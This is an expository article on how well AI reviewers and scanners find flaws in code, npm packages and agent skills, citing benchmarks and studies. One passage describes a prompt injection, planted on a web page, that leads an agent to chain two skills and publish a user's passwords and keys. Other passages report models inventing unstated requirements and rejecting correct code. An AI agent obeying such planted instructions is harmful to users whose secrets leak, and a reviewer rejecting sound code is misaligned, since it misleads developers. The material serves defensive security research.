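Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each run of an AI reviewer has, on average, a 50% chance of finding any given flaw. A defender runs the reviewer on the code, fixes every flaw the runs find, and releases the program. An attacker then runs the same reviewer ten times. The table shows the chance that the attacker finds at least one remaining flaw.

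| Defender's runs | If runs are independent | With κ = 6.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 48% | 67% |
| 10 | 1% | 14% |

A defender who reviews once gains almost no protection against an attacker who is willing to repeat the review. Ten runs help a great deal, but much less than predicted by the model that assumes independent runs. The defender also has to check and repair every finding before the attacker starts, while the attacker can stop checking at the first working exploit.

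The table assumes that both sides use the same reviewer, which favours the defender. In HoF-Bench, a defender who made four passes with GPT-5.6 Luna would have missed 30 of the 95 CVEs. An attacker who made four passes with each of the other nine models would have found 19 of those 30.

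## What makes a whole package harder to review than its source code?

The reviews described so far examined a fixed copy of some source code. But companies get much of the code they run from packages, which they install with tools such as npm, the package manager for JavaScript. Besides source files, a package contains instructions for the installer, and installing it usually brings in other packages, so someone who has read every source file may still not know what will run.

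### One package, taken apart

Suppose the company wants its website to produce reports as PDF files, and a developer installs an npm package named `report-pdf`. The package is imaginary, but its manifest, a file called `package.json`, has the usual parts:

```json
{
  "name": "report-pdf",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "main": "dist/index.js",
  "scripts": { "postinstall": "node setup.js" },
  "dependencies": { "font-tools": "^1.4.0" }
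}
```

The `main` line gives the entry point, the file that runs when another program loads the package. A tool often generates this file, because many authors write in TypeScript, a related language, and publish the JavaScript produced from it. A reviewer who reads the project's public repository may therefore be reading different code from what npm delivers, and nothing in the repository proves that the two match.

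The `scripts` line matters more for security. npm runs a package's install scripts automatically, with the user's full permissions, before any program has called the package (Guo, Liu et al., 2026, *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*). So `setup.js` can read the developer's files and open network connections even if the developer never creates a PDF. No other file has to mention `setup.js`, so an AI reviewer that starts at the entry point and follows the calls can miss it.

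The `dependencies` line allows any version of `font-tools` from 1.4.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0, and npm chooses one at installation. Two developers who install `report-pdf` a month apart can therefore get different code. The company can record exact versions in a lockfile for its own website, but a reviewer looking only at the source of `report-pdf` doesn't see that file. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research that found that installing an average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 third-party packages. An attacker can also publish a package under the name of one of the company's private packages, hoping that npm fetches the public one by mistake.

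Finally, a package can behave differently on different machines. `setup.js` might download a program built for the developer's operating system, or do nothing unless it finds a certain password in the computer's settings. A reader can see that the script downloads something, but can't know what the server will send later.

In the notation from earlier, the bugs in a program P were Π_P(I) ∩ ERR. For a package, P depends on the installation date and the machine, so anyone who claims that a review was exhaustive also has to state the exact versions installed, the operating system and the settings. A clean review of `report-pdf` on Linux in May gives little information about a Windows installation in June, after `font-tools` has released version 1.5.0.

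### An honest mistake or a deliberate attack

*Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes vulnerable packages, which have weaknesses their authors did not intend, from malicious packages, which contain harmful behaviour that somebody put there on purpose. The attacker may be the package's own author.

The npm package `arpping`, which checks whether machines on a network respond, contains an honest mistake. Version 2.0.0 builds a shell command by pasting in the caller's address. If an attacker can choose the address and sends `10.0.0.1; id`, the shell contacts the machine and then runs the attacker's command, `id`. A reviewer can find this flaw by following the address to the shell command. How serious it is depends on whether the calling program checks addresses first.

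A malicious `setup.js` that sends the developer's passwords to its author would need no input from an outsider, so a search for attacker-controlled data reaching a sink might find nothing. If the package makes PDFs, the reviewer has to ask whether it has any reason to read passwords.

### Confirming honest mistakes in npm packages

*Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (Ni, Christodorescu and Jia, April 2026) presents LLMVD.js, an AI reviewer for mistakes like the one in `arpping`. It looks for taint-style flaws, in which data from an attacker reaches a dangerous operation. It covers path traversal, command injection, code injection (the attacker's text runs as program code) and prototype pollution (the attacker changes the template that JavaScript objects inherit from, which can affect objects throughout the program).

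LLMVD.js has four agents, all using GPT-5-mini. The Finder explores the package and lists suspicious places, with instructions to list too many rather than too few. The Judge discards places that outside input can't reach, assuming that it can reach every function the package exports. A third agent works out what an exploit would need, such as which function to call and which checks to get past. The Exploiter then writes a proof of concept, runs it, reads the output and tries again if it fails.

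An oracle checks whether the exploit worked. For path traversal, the exploit must read and print a file that the harness planted. For code injection, it must call a marker function. If no exploit succeeds, the tool may start again, for up to three attempts in total. Ni and colleagues then checked every exploit that passed by hand.

| Packages | Number | Passed the oracle | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
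| Public benchmarks of known flaws | 517 | 490 | 433 (84%) |
| Private collection with known vulnerable code | 259 | 256 | 244 (94%) |
| Published in December 2025, flaws unknown | 260 | 84 | 36 (14%) |

On the public benchmarks, the best earlier tool that had to search the whole package exploited 111 of the 517, or about 21%. These earlier tools trace data through the code by fixed rules and use a constraint solver to construct an input. One of them, Explode.js, reached 43% when the researchers told it which file was vulnerable. NodeMedic-FINE, an older tool, has an advantage on the private collection because its developers used it to build the collection, yet it produced working exploits for only 49% of the packages.

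LLMVD.js got up to three attempts at each package, so the 84% is not the recall of a single run. The figure also counts packages rather than flaws, so it doesn't show that the tool found everything in a package. A separate comparison, which comes closer to measuring that, found that the Finder's reports covered about 94% of the files that the benchmarks list as vulnerable. About a quarter of its reports concerned other files, and these may be false alarms or flaws that the benchmarks omit.

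GPT-5-mini might have recognised the benchmark packages from its training data. To test this, Ni and colleagues renamed variables and functions, removed comments and reformatted the code in 143 packages. LLMVD.js confirmed flaws in 108 of them before the change and 107 afterwards. The only package in which it no longer confirmed a flaw was lodash, a widely used library with about 1,046 files. Without meaningful names, the Finder kept listing folders and searching for patterns until it reached its limit of 54 steps, and it reported nothing.

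The 260 recent packages are the hardest test, because nobody knew what flaws they contained. LLMVD.js found 36 with exploitable flaws, while none of the earlier tools exploited more than two. Ni and colleagues searched 17,151 packages for suspicious text patterns, such as a call to `eval`, and drew the 260 from the matches, so 36 out of 260 (14%) can't be taken as the share of all new npm packages that are vulnerable.

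The oracle was also much less reliable on these packages. Of the exploits that passed it, manual inspection confirmed 88% on the public benchmarks but only 43% on the recent packages. Some of the rejected exploits called test or example code that no outside program would use, and others replaced a built-in function to imitate a missing operating system. The inspection rules were strict, and the researchers were still re-examining some rejected cases. Still, an exploit that runs is weaker evidence of a flaw when nobody knows beforehand that the code has one.

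Package size was seldom the obstacle, because most npm packages are small enough for a model to read whole. Ninety percent of the recent packages contain less than about 147,000 tokens of JavaScript, and GPT-5 models can take in about 400,000 at once. Success still became less common as packages grew, and including their dependencies would take far more tokens.

A more important limit is that LLMVD.js covers only four flaw types, each with a recognisable sink and a simple oracle. It is not built to find a missing permission check, such as the one that lets Alice download Bob's report.

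### When the evidence is in another file

A missing check is hard to find partly because there is no incorrect line to notice. Suppose the company's invoice endpoint checks that the customer owns the invoice, but the download endpoint doesn't check that the customer owns the report. Someone who reads only the download code sees nothing wrong. The best evidence of the omission is in the invoice code, which the download code never calls.

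Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this difficulty in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, a study of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). They scored separately whether a reviewer blocked a dangerous change and whether it named the flaw that made the change dangerous. The two scores can differ a great deal. In one case, a new feature let users resume a stored AI session by sending its identifier, but unchanged code never checked that the session belonged to the user's project. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial AI reviewer, blocked the change because of an unrelated problem with how the browser displayed secrets. Fixing that problem would have left the session data exposed.

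Chen and colleagues also tested whether an agent would do better if it could search the whole repository and use tools freely. They ran a commercial Codex agent twice on each of seven dangerous changes, but don't state its model version.

| Where the decisive evidence was | Changes | Runs that blocked the change | Changes whose true flaw the agent named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged code in a file that the change touched | 4 | 6 of 8 | 3 |
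| Comparable code in another file, with no direct link | 3 | 4 of 6 | 0 |

In one of the three hardest cases, from the login software authentik, a change to one way of logging in left out an access check that the ordinary login page performs. None of the four changed files mentions that page. The agent approved the change in one run and blocked it in the other, but did not name the missing check either time. A team that counted only blocked changes would have recorded the block as a success.

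The test is too small to give a failure rate, and the researchers chose the cases deliberately. They also built a competing reviewer, PRGuard, designed to fetch this kind of comparable code, and used the authentik case to develop it. Still, CodeRabbit's results show a similar pattern. It named the true flaw in 16 of 24 changes where the evidence was in the touched files, and in none of seven where it was elsewhere.

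In PRGuard's repeated runs, the decision to block a change can be less stable than the diagnosis of its flaw. When GPT-5.5 reviewed 44 dangerous changes a second time, it reversed its decision to block or allow 18% of them, but changed whether it named the true flaw in only 5%. With DeepSeek v4-pro, the figures were 25% and 7%. In some of these cases, the tool probably found the same flaw both times but judged its importance differently.

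### When the flaw is in the combination

Packages that are each harmless alone can also create a flaw when combined. The best evidence comes from agent skills, which are packages for AI agents. A skill contains written instructions for a task, often with scripts and reference files, and may declare which tools it uses. The agent loads the instructions when they are relevant to a task and can run the scripts with the permissions the user has granted.

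Gandhi and colleagues describe two imaginary skills written by different people. One backs up the user's passwords and keys to a shared folder. The other helps with debugging by uploading recent files from that folder to a public website, on the assumption that they are only diagnostic logs. Each does what its users want. But if an attacker plants instructions on a web page that the agent reads, the agent may run the backup and then the upload, which would publish the passwords and keys. A reviewer who examined only one of the skills would not see the whole attack path.

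Gandhi and colleagues' scanner looks for such paths by building a graph of the connections between skills, such as a file that one skill writes and another reads. Fixed rules find some connections, and a language model proposes others from the instructions. In a benchmark with 267 dangerous sets of skills, the rules alone found 146 without any false alarms. Adding the model's connections raised the share found from 55% to 99%, but the scanner then also flagged 7% of the safe sets. A final check of the evidence lowered false alarms to 2.4% and the share found to 95%. These figures are averages over five runs, measured by the scanner's developers.

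The scanner reported two such flaws among 1,587 real skills from 75 popular repositories, and the researchers demonstrated a working attack for each. The same search found 53 confirmed weaknesses within single skills, so flaws from combinations may be rare, but the result doesn't establish how many were present. The 1,587 skills form about 1.26 million pairs and 665 million groups of three, and a user's risk depends on which skills they install together. Reviewers can't check every future combination before a skill is published, but when they review one user's installed skills, they know which ones to check together.

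### Scanners that look at different things

Agent skills are also the best-measured case of scanners disagreeing about the same package. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compares three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace, as of 31 May 2026. VirusTotal collects the verdicts of about 70 antivirus engines on a skill's files. A static analysis tool searches code and text for dangerous patterns. SkillSpector, made by NVIDIA, uses rules and a language model to judge whether the instructions give the agent risky powers. Some of the researchers work for NVIDIA and others for the foundation behind ClawHub.

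| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31,853 | 47.2% |
| Exactly one | 29,153 | 43.2% |
| Exactly two | 5,979 | 8.9% |
| All three | 468 | 0.7% |

The share of skills that all three scanners flagged was 0.69%. The scanners also agreed on another 47%, in that none of them raised a flag, although this group includes some skills for which a scanner returned no result. Among the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, all three flagged 1.3%.

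The 1.3% overlap exaggerates the scanners' disagreement because they flag such different numbers of skills. SkillSpector flagged 32,856, about half the marketplace, and the static tool flagged 4,434, so all three could have agreed on at most 4,434. If the scanners had flagged skills independently at these rates, all three would have flagged about 167 of the same skills. They actually agreed on 468, nearly three times as many. SkillSpector also flagged 79% of the skills that the static tool flagged.

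The scanners mostly look for different things. ClawHub's automated review labelled 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of them and SkillSpector only 14, while no scanner had flagged 50. Of the skills the review labelled only suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%. The labels come from a language model that had seen the scanners' results, so they aren't an independent measure of accuracy. But the pattern makes sense, since antivirus engines look for known malware and SkillSpector looks for excessive powers, which an honest skill may also have.

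Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Context Matters* when they compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from another marketplace, Skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one and 33 by all five.

They then took skills that two scanners had both flagged and compared them with the projects they came from. A scanner might flag a skill that deletes cloud servers, but the skill makes sense in a project for managing them. Of 2,887 flagged cases, only 15 still looked suspicious. This suggests that most of the flags were false alarms about malice, but a language model made the comparison and read at most a few hundred lines from each project. Two people checked a sample of 18 projects and judged all of them harmless, but with a sample that small, up to about 15% could still be harmful. An honest project can also contain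 a vulnerable skill, so the result doesn't show that the other 2,872 are free of vulnerabilities.

The study also found a risk that reviewing a skill's contents would not reveal. Two marketplaces list skills but fetch them from the skill authors' repositories, and seven of those repositories belonged to accounts that no longer existed. An attacker could have registered the old account names and replaced the code of 121 skills after any review. The researchers reserved the names to prevent this.

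Repeated runs of one scanner disagree much less than different scanners do. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, to decide whether suspicious skills were vulnerable. Across three runs at temperature zero, 94.5% of the 12,847 candidates got the same verdict each time, and about 700 did not. Rewording the prompt changed more verdicts, with 91% agreement across three versions.

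This 5.5% is much smaller than the run-to-run differences in earlier sections, but the task was also much narrower. Rules and other scanners had already chosen the candidates, and the model only had to answer yes or no for each. Two runs can both call a skill vulnerable while pointing to different flaws. Liu and colleagues use "vulnerable" for malicious code, careless code and merely risky patterns, because their scanner can't reliably tell them apart.

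### Detecting malicious npm packages

To study deliberate attacks rather than mistakes, Guo and colleagues collected 6,420 malicious npm package versions and 7,288 popular harmless packages for a study published in October 2026. Three experts reviewed the malicious versions, 72% of which used install scripts for the attack. In 21%, the harmful command was in the manifest and none of the JavaScript files contained malicious code, so a reviewer who read only those files could not have found the attack.

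An install script is weak evidence that a package is malicious, since ordinary tools such as husky and prisma use them to set themselves up. Guo and colleagues describe the general difficulty as a gap between capability and intent. The same JavaScript call can start a build tool or give an attacker control of the machine. They tested 11 detectors, some in several versions, and the tools handled this gap quite differently.

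| Detector | How it judges a package | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, without running the package | Flags any use of sensitive operations | 98.7% | 50.4% |
| GENIE | Requires strict evidence, such as several kinds of system data going to one address | 46.1% | 99.8% |
| GuardDog | Rules for install scripts, suspicious links and data flow | 89.9% | 97.0% |
| SocketAI | GPT-4.1 mini, told to challenge its own suspicions | 44.4% | 98.2% |
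| IntelGuard | GPT-4.1 mini, shown similar known attacks | 93.8% | 98.2% |

Packj found nearly all the malware, but it also flagged more than 6,200 of the 7,288 harmless packages. SocketAI and IntelGuard used the same model, yet their recall differed by 49 percentage points. SocketAI's prompts led the model to drop correct suspicions, and SocketAI read at most 20 files per package. Guo and colleagues rebuilt SocketAI from its published description, so the commercial version may do better.

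IntelGuard searches a library drawn from more than 8,000 reports on past attacks and shows the model similar cases. The test used already-reported malware, so the library may cover some of the same packages, and recall on new attacks could be lower. GuardDog scores almost as well without a language model, but two of its 22 rules produced over 90% of its detections, and it caught only 7% of the packages that assemble and run code on the fly.

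About 80% of the malicious packages did not try to avoid detection. Those that check what kind of machine they are running on were among the hardest to catch, although the study gives two different averages for the detectors' success, 39.5% and 51.7%. Reading such a package may not show what it does on a particular machine, which is a reason to run it.

### Running the package

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a reviewer can run a package and record which files it opens, which commands it starts and where it sends data. This can reveal behaviour hidden in an install script or a downloaded program, but it doesn't explain the purpose of that behaviour. When Packj ran the npm packages and recorded their actions, its recall was 95.5% but its precision was only 56.8%.

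*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, August 2026) describes a tool that tries to solve this for agent skills. The tool works out from a skill's description what the skill needs to do, then checks its files for anything that might go further and plans a test for each suspicion. For example, if a skill for formatting documents contains code that searches for passwords, the tool plants a fake password file.

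Each test takes four runs of the same task, because the agent performs it both with and without the skill in each of two environments, an ordinary one and one with the bait. If the agent opens the fake password file only when the skill is on, the skill probably caused it. SkillSentry reports a violation only if the agent completed the action, the action can be traced to the skill's own files, and the advertised task doesn't require it.

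In its developers' tests on a benchmark called SkillTrustBench, SkillSentry detected 96% of the harmful skills and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones. Two rival scanners detected about 97% but wrongly flagged around half of the harmless skills. SkillSentry also did well when the harmful skills had been rewritten to look harmless, although it missed a quarter of those disguised by one method.

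A sandbox run can only show what happens under the conditions it creates. If a package steals passwords only on Windows, a test on Linux won't reveal the theft. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 possible environments, and testing all of them for every package would be slow. SkillSentry narrows the search by scanning the files for likely triggers, so it can miss triggers it doesn't recognise. It also uses a language model to simulate parts of the environment, which may not behave like a real computer.

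SkillSentry marks a test "unresolved" if it never reached the suspicious behaviour, similar to the "needs repro" category in Cloudflare's harness. Even its most favourable verdict is only "no verified violation". If `setup.js` downloads a program from its author's server, the server can send a harmless program during the test and a harmful one the next day.

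## How does a reviewer judge security when nobody has specified it?

A sandbox can record that a PDF package's `setup.js` opened the developer's password file, but somebody still has to decide whether the package should have done that. An AI reviewer has to make the same kind of decision about ordinary code, and how hard it is depends on the security property.

Some security properties apply to almost any program. No C program should read past the end of a buffer, and hardly any program should let a stranger choose a shell command for it to run, though a build server runs its users' commands by design. Other properties depend on the program. One company's website should show Alice her own report but not Bob's, while a site that publishes its reports should show all of them to everyone. An upload limit of 5 megabytes suits profile pictures but is too small for a video site.

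A harness can test a general property without knowing what the program is for. A memory-error detector, for example, works the same way on a web browser and a font library. To test for command injection, the harness can send input that, if the injection works, will only create a file with an unusual name, then look for the file. Ni and colleagues call such oracles easy to build, because the attack leaves a visible side effect.

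No such test exists for Alice receiving Bob's report. The server sends the file the same way whether reports are meant to be private or public, so the reviewer has to know the rule or guess it.

### Is arpping vulnerable?

The npm package `arpping` looks like an easy case, since its flaw is command injection. Simplified, the `ping` function in version 2.0.0 does this:

```javascript
ping(addresses) {
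  for (const ip of addresses) {
    exec(`ping ${ip}`);
  }
}
```

`exec` passes its text to the shell, so a command added after a semicolon in the address runs too. Whether this is a vulnerability depends on whether callers may pass text that a stranger chose, which neither the code nor the documentation specifies. On npm's *arpping* page, the author describes a tool for finding devices on a local network and explains that `ping` takes an array of IP addresses, but doesn't mention where the addresses may come from.

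If callers may pass untrusted text to `arpping`, a developer could reasonably build a web page where visitors type an address to see whether a machine is online, and any visitor could run commands on the server. In that case the fault lies in `arpping`, so its maintainer has to fix it and everyone who uses it has to upgrade. Snyk's *arpping@0.1.6 vulnerabilities* gives this answer, listing the behaviour as high-severity remote code execution in all versions before 3.0.0.

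Suppose instead that callers must pass only addresses they trust. Anyone who can call `ping` directly is already running JavaScript on the machine and could call `exec` themselves, so `ping` doesn't let them do anything new. If a website passes a visitor's text to `ping` unchecked, the vulnerability is in the website. Under this rule, someone reviewing `arpping` alone should report at most a bug or a missing warning, and someone reviewing a program that uses it has to check where the addresses come from.

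Running the attack doesn't show which of these answers is right. Snyk's proof of concept calls `ping` with the malicious text already in place, so it would succeed either way. LLMVD.js builds in the first answer by assuming that outside input can reach every function a package exports.

The first answer seems better for `arpping`. A developer who reads that a function takes IP addresses has no reason to expect it to use a shell, and the fix is easy because Node.js can start `ping` without one. But the same reasoning would be absurd for `exec`, which runs whatever text it receives. Nobody reports that as a vulnerability, because running commands is its documented purpose.

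Whether the reviewer trusts callers affects both stability and recall. In a library with twenty exported functions like `ping`, a reviewer that distrusts callers in one run and trusts them in the next would report twenty vulnerabilities and then none, even if it read every line correctly both times. The second run would have a recall of zero against a list of advisories like Snyk's.

### Opening a file in Emacs

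People disagree about responsibility in the same way. Nguyen (2026), in *vim vs emacs vs Claude*, describes asking Claude in March 2026 to look for flaws in Vim and Emacs. Claude found that opening a harmless text file in Emacs could run an attacker's program.

When a user opens a file, Emacs runs Git to check whether the file's folder is under version control. Git reads a settings file in the folder's hidden `.git` directory. One setting, `core.fsmonitor`, can name a program for Git to run whenever it looks for changed files. An attacker can therefore send someone an archive containing a plain text file and a `.git` directory that sets `core.fsmonitor` to the attacker's program. If the victim unpacks the archive and opens the text file in Emacs, the program runs without warning.

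The Emacs maintainers declined to change this and attributed the problem to Git. They have a good case, because Git reads the setting and starts the program, and other software that calls Git is exposed in the same way. Nguyen links to an earlier advisory that describes the problem in programming environments and shell prompts. One fix in Git would protect all of them.

Nguyen argues that the victim only opened a text file, while Emacs runs Git in its default configuration and could disable the dangerous setting each time. Nguyen tested that change and found that it blocked the attack. Both sides agreed on what the software does, and reading more code would not have settled which project should prevent the attack.

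The flaw that Claude found in Vim caused no such argument, and Vim's maintainers released a fix the day after the report. Vim uses a sandbox to run certain instructions embedded in files, so the intended rule was already clear, and the attack broke it by escaping the sandbox.

### Just a bug

The dispute in the curl project involves many more findings. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), describes a scan in which Anthropic's Mythos model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in May. In November, he writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Anthropic's free scanning service sent the project 45 more. The table shows how curl's maintainers judged both lists.

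| Maintainers' verdict | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Real problem, but "just a bug" | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug, or wrong | 3 | 4 |
| Total reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |

Stenberg considers the November reports high in quality but thinks they label far too many problems as vulnerabilities. Many describe theoretical problems that no user has encountered. In this batch, 80% of the reported vulnerabilities turned out to be just bugs, compared with about 43% of those curl received earlier in 2026. One finding was backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the flaw it described.

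Of the scanner's 45 reports, 41 identified something worth fixing. The scanner rated 44 of the 45 low severity, so most of its disagreement with the maintainers was over whether a problem was a low-severity vulnerability or not a vulnerability at all. The maintainers have been gradually raising the bar for low severity, and now dismiss unlikely attacks that they might once have accepted. The same 45 reports on the same curl code could therefore have produced more than five accepted vulnerabilities a year earlier.

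Precision on the November list is therefore 11% if only accepted vulnerabilities count and 91% if any real problem counts.

### How many flaws depend on intent

These disputes matter because most vulnerabilities are not memory errors. In NOVA's scan of open-source projects, memory and calculation errors made up 557 of the 14,090 findings, or 4%. Adding resource problems, such as inputs that make a program run out of memory, raises the total to 1,121, or 8%. Zou describes all of these as types that fuzzers already handle well. The other 92% include missing access checks, path traversal, code injection and requests that an attacker tricks a server into making.

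The 92% figure overstates how many findings depend on a program's particular rules, because it includes path traversal and code injection, which have general oracles like those of LLMVD.js. Some resource problems in the other 8%, though, depend on how much work the program is supposed to handle. Zou gives no separate total for access control, but reports that it dominates the findings in PHP, Java and Python. That total is probably large, since the PHP and Java projects alone account for 4,524 findings, nearly a third of all findings.

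NOVA replays every exploit in a clean environment. For a missing access check, the replay shows that one user can reach another's data, but not whether the program is meant to allow it. That is a separate judgement, and outsiders can't see how often maintainers agreed with it because the projects are unnamed.

The security company Theori used Xint, its own commercial scanner, to scan 28 applications that AI had written or rewritten. Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* (July 2026) presents the results. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, built 27 small applications from scratch, some from a careful description of a link-shortening service and others from a casual request for a simple message board. The 28th was a large, mature content-management system that AI had rewritten to make it more secure.

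| Type of flaw | 27 small applications | Rewritten content-management system |
|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 71 (36%) | 22 (9%) |
| Access control | 22 (11%) | 66 (28%) |
| All other types | 103 (53%) | 150 (63%) |
| Total | 196 | 238 |

Resource exhaustion was the most common type overall, with 93 of the 434 findings. For example, the applications returned lists of unlimited length or accepted any number of requests. In Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*, Theori's technology chief, Andrew Wesie, says that avoiding these flaws requires knowing how many requests per second a service should handle. According to the article, this number often appears nowhere in the code.

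The models made these omissions when writing code, so the omissions aren't evidence that AI reviewers overlook missing limits. Xint's scanner found them without being told what the limits should be. A reviewer can notice that an upload has no size limit, but it has much more trouble judging a limit of 2 gigabytes, which may be a mistake or a decision. Even a missing limit may be harmless, for example if another server in front of the application already restricts requests.

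The rise in access-control flaws from 11% to 28% fits the idea that program-specific rules become harder to follow as a program grows. In the small applications, the models usually added simple checks without being asked, such as stopping one user from editing another's post. In the large system, they missed finer rules, for example by letting someone in charge of one message board edit a different board.

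Access control makes up a larger share of findings in the large application partly because resource flaws account for more than a third of findings in the small ones, which lowers the share of every other category. Without resource flaws, access control still makes up 31% of findings in the large application and 18% in the small ones, but the 31% comes from a single program. Theori describes exploitability as proven for all 434 findings in its main text, but says in its caveats that nobody ran them as live exploits.

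### Requirements that nobody stated

A reviewer that doesn't know the rules can also invent them. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested this with more than 700 short programming exercises, each with a written description, a correct solution and a faulty one. Five models judged, without running the code, whether a solution met the description. In the simplest version of the task they answered only yes or no, and in the most demanding they also explained and repaired any fault, much as security reviewers do. The table shows how often three of the models rejected correct solutions from two of the exercise collections.

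| Model | Exercises | Correct code rejected, yes or no only | Correct code rejected, with explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | 26.2% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | MBPP | 35.9% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HumanEval | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MBPP | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | HumanEval | 25.6% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MBPP | 34.7% | 39.6% |

The longer instructions made the models less likely to accept faulty code, but they also made GPT-4o reject many more correct solutions. On HumanEval, the number of faulty solutions it accepted fell from 4 to 0, while the number of correct solutions it rejected rose from 43 to 120.

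Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections by their main reason. In 14% of them, the model had added a requirement that the description didn't contain. In nearly half, it misread the code and claimed a logic fault that wasn't there. The lack of a stated intent therefore explains only some of the errors, although a security reviewer with no description has more room to add its own requirements. Some rejections may have been fair, since many MBPP descriptions are a single sentence and leave details open.

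These results are weak evidence about today's AI reviewers, because the models date from 2024 and 2025 and couldn't test their findings, and the exercises concern ordinary correctness. But they suggest that asking a model to explain and repair faults can make it report more faults, real or not.

### What code and convention reveal

Many security engineers would reply that a program's intent is usually clear. Programmers leave evidence of it in names, comments, tests and the checks they did remember to write, such as the ownership check on the invoice endpoint. Stenberg, though unimpressed by the publicity around Mythos, credits AI tools with using this evidence. They detect code that contradicts its own comments, misuses another library or departs from the protocol it implements, and they find far more flaws than older tools did.

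The best support for this reply comes from violations of program-specific rules that received public identifiers (CVEs). Anthropic lists two from its scanning programme under "broken authorization". In Gitea, which hosts code repositories, a key meant for one repository could give access to data in another. In Temporal, which runs automated workflows, a user of one namespace could interfere with or even delete workflows in another. No general detector looks for either flaw. But a reviewer could infer the rule from the design, because single-repository keys and separate namespaces would have little point if they didn't keep users apart.

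Two examples don't show how often such inferences succeed, and most of the public CVEs on Anthropic's list are memory errors. The programme's 94.2% confirmation rate is good evidence that the models read code accurately, but poor evidence that they know what each project intends, because the rate includes real bugs outside a project's threat model.

A reviewer can also infer intent from past repairs. VulInstruct, Zhu and colleagues' system, turns them into written expectations. It derived the certificate-checking rule mentioned earlier from a repair to the messaging library libgadu, then used the rule to recognise the same omission in the web filter e2guardian. It also found a previously unknown high-severity flaw, CVE-2025-56538. However, on a standard benchmark in 2025, its recall was only 37.7%, and it told vulnerable code from its repaired version in 17.2% of pairs. Newer models may do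 better, but a reviewer can learn only shared rules from other projects' repairs, so it can't learn from them whether Bob's report is private.

A reviewer that relies on convention can also mistake deliberate exceptions for vulnerabilities. Three of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos "confirmed" in curl in May were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described. The analysis covered curl's two main source folders, so Mythos may not have read the documentation that would have changed its verdict.

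The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, tried to prevent such reports before scanning 230 repositories with Claude Mythos 5 in August 2026. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes how 75 project committees first wrote down what their software trusts by design, what it leaves to the people who run it, and what is out of scope. Security staff then checked each description against the code. Scans that used a description cost about a fifth less than scans without one, because the model did less work rediscovering decisions the projects had already made. Anthropic donated the scanning capacity. The foundation did not publish how many false alarms the scans produced with and without the descriptions.

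## Do written specifications make a review more complete or more stable?

The descriptions that Apache's committees wrote before their scan are one form of security specification. Other forms are more precise, and a machine can check some of them. Suppose the company with the download endpoint decides that customers may download only their own reports. It could write that rule in four ways, listed from least to most precise.

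| Form | The company's decision in that form | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model in prose | Customers can request any file name, and one customer's reports are private from the others. | Which code has to enforce this |
| Rule for a type of weakness | Before a server sends a stored file, it must check that the requester may have it. | Who may have which file |
| Invariant written as an assertion | `assert report.owner == user`, on the line before the endpoint returns the file | Requests that nobody has tried, and other endpoints |
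| Formal property | In every possible execution, for every file f and user u: sent(f, u) ⇒ owner(f) = u | Whether this is what the company wanted |

An assertion is a line of code that stops the program when a condition is false. With this one in place, Alice's request for `bob-march.pdf` causes an error that a fuzzer or an AI reviewer can notice. An assertion checks only the requests that somebody sends, whereas a formal property covers every execution, and a tool can try to prove it or search for a counterexample. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes BMC-Agent, a system in which a language model infers what each function may assume and must guarantee. A model checker then looks for violations in all executions up to a fixed length.

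A more precise specification forces people to make decisions that they can postpone in prose. For example, the assertion would block an administrator who opens Alice's report to answer a support question, while a reader of the prose version need not consider administrators.

A specification can improve a review by narrowing the code to examine, giving the reviewer a better question, or adding a check that a computer can run. Many studies change several of these together, so a higher score doesn't show which one helped. HoF-Bench's generated briefings produced only a small gain, which suggests that background in prose may add little by itself.

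### Rules written from past repairs

Zhu and colleagues' system, VulInstruct, tests the effect of rules without changing the scope. It puts written rules into the prompt and does not train the reviewing model, despite the word "teaching" in the paper's title.

Zhu and colleagues obtained the rules by having DeepSeek-V3 compare the vulnerable and repaired versions of 1,338 functions and state what each repair showed the code must do. When VulInstruct reviews a new function, it retrieves ten similar past cases with their rules and ten related CVE records. The model scores each item's relevance from 1 to 10 and discards anything below 6. It then writes more rules from the remaining CVE records and judges the function against everything it has kept. IBM's scanner uses rules from past CVEs to choose which places to examine, whereas VulInstruct's rules affect only how the model judges a function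 it has been given.

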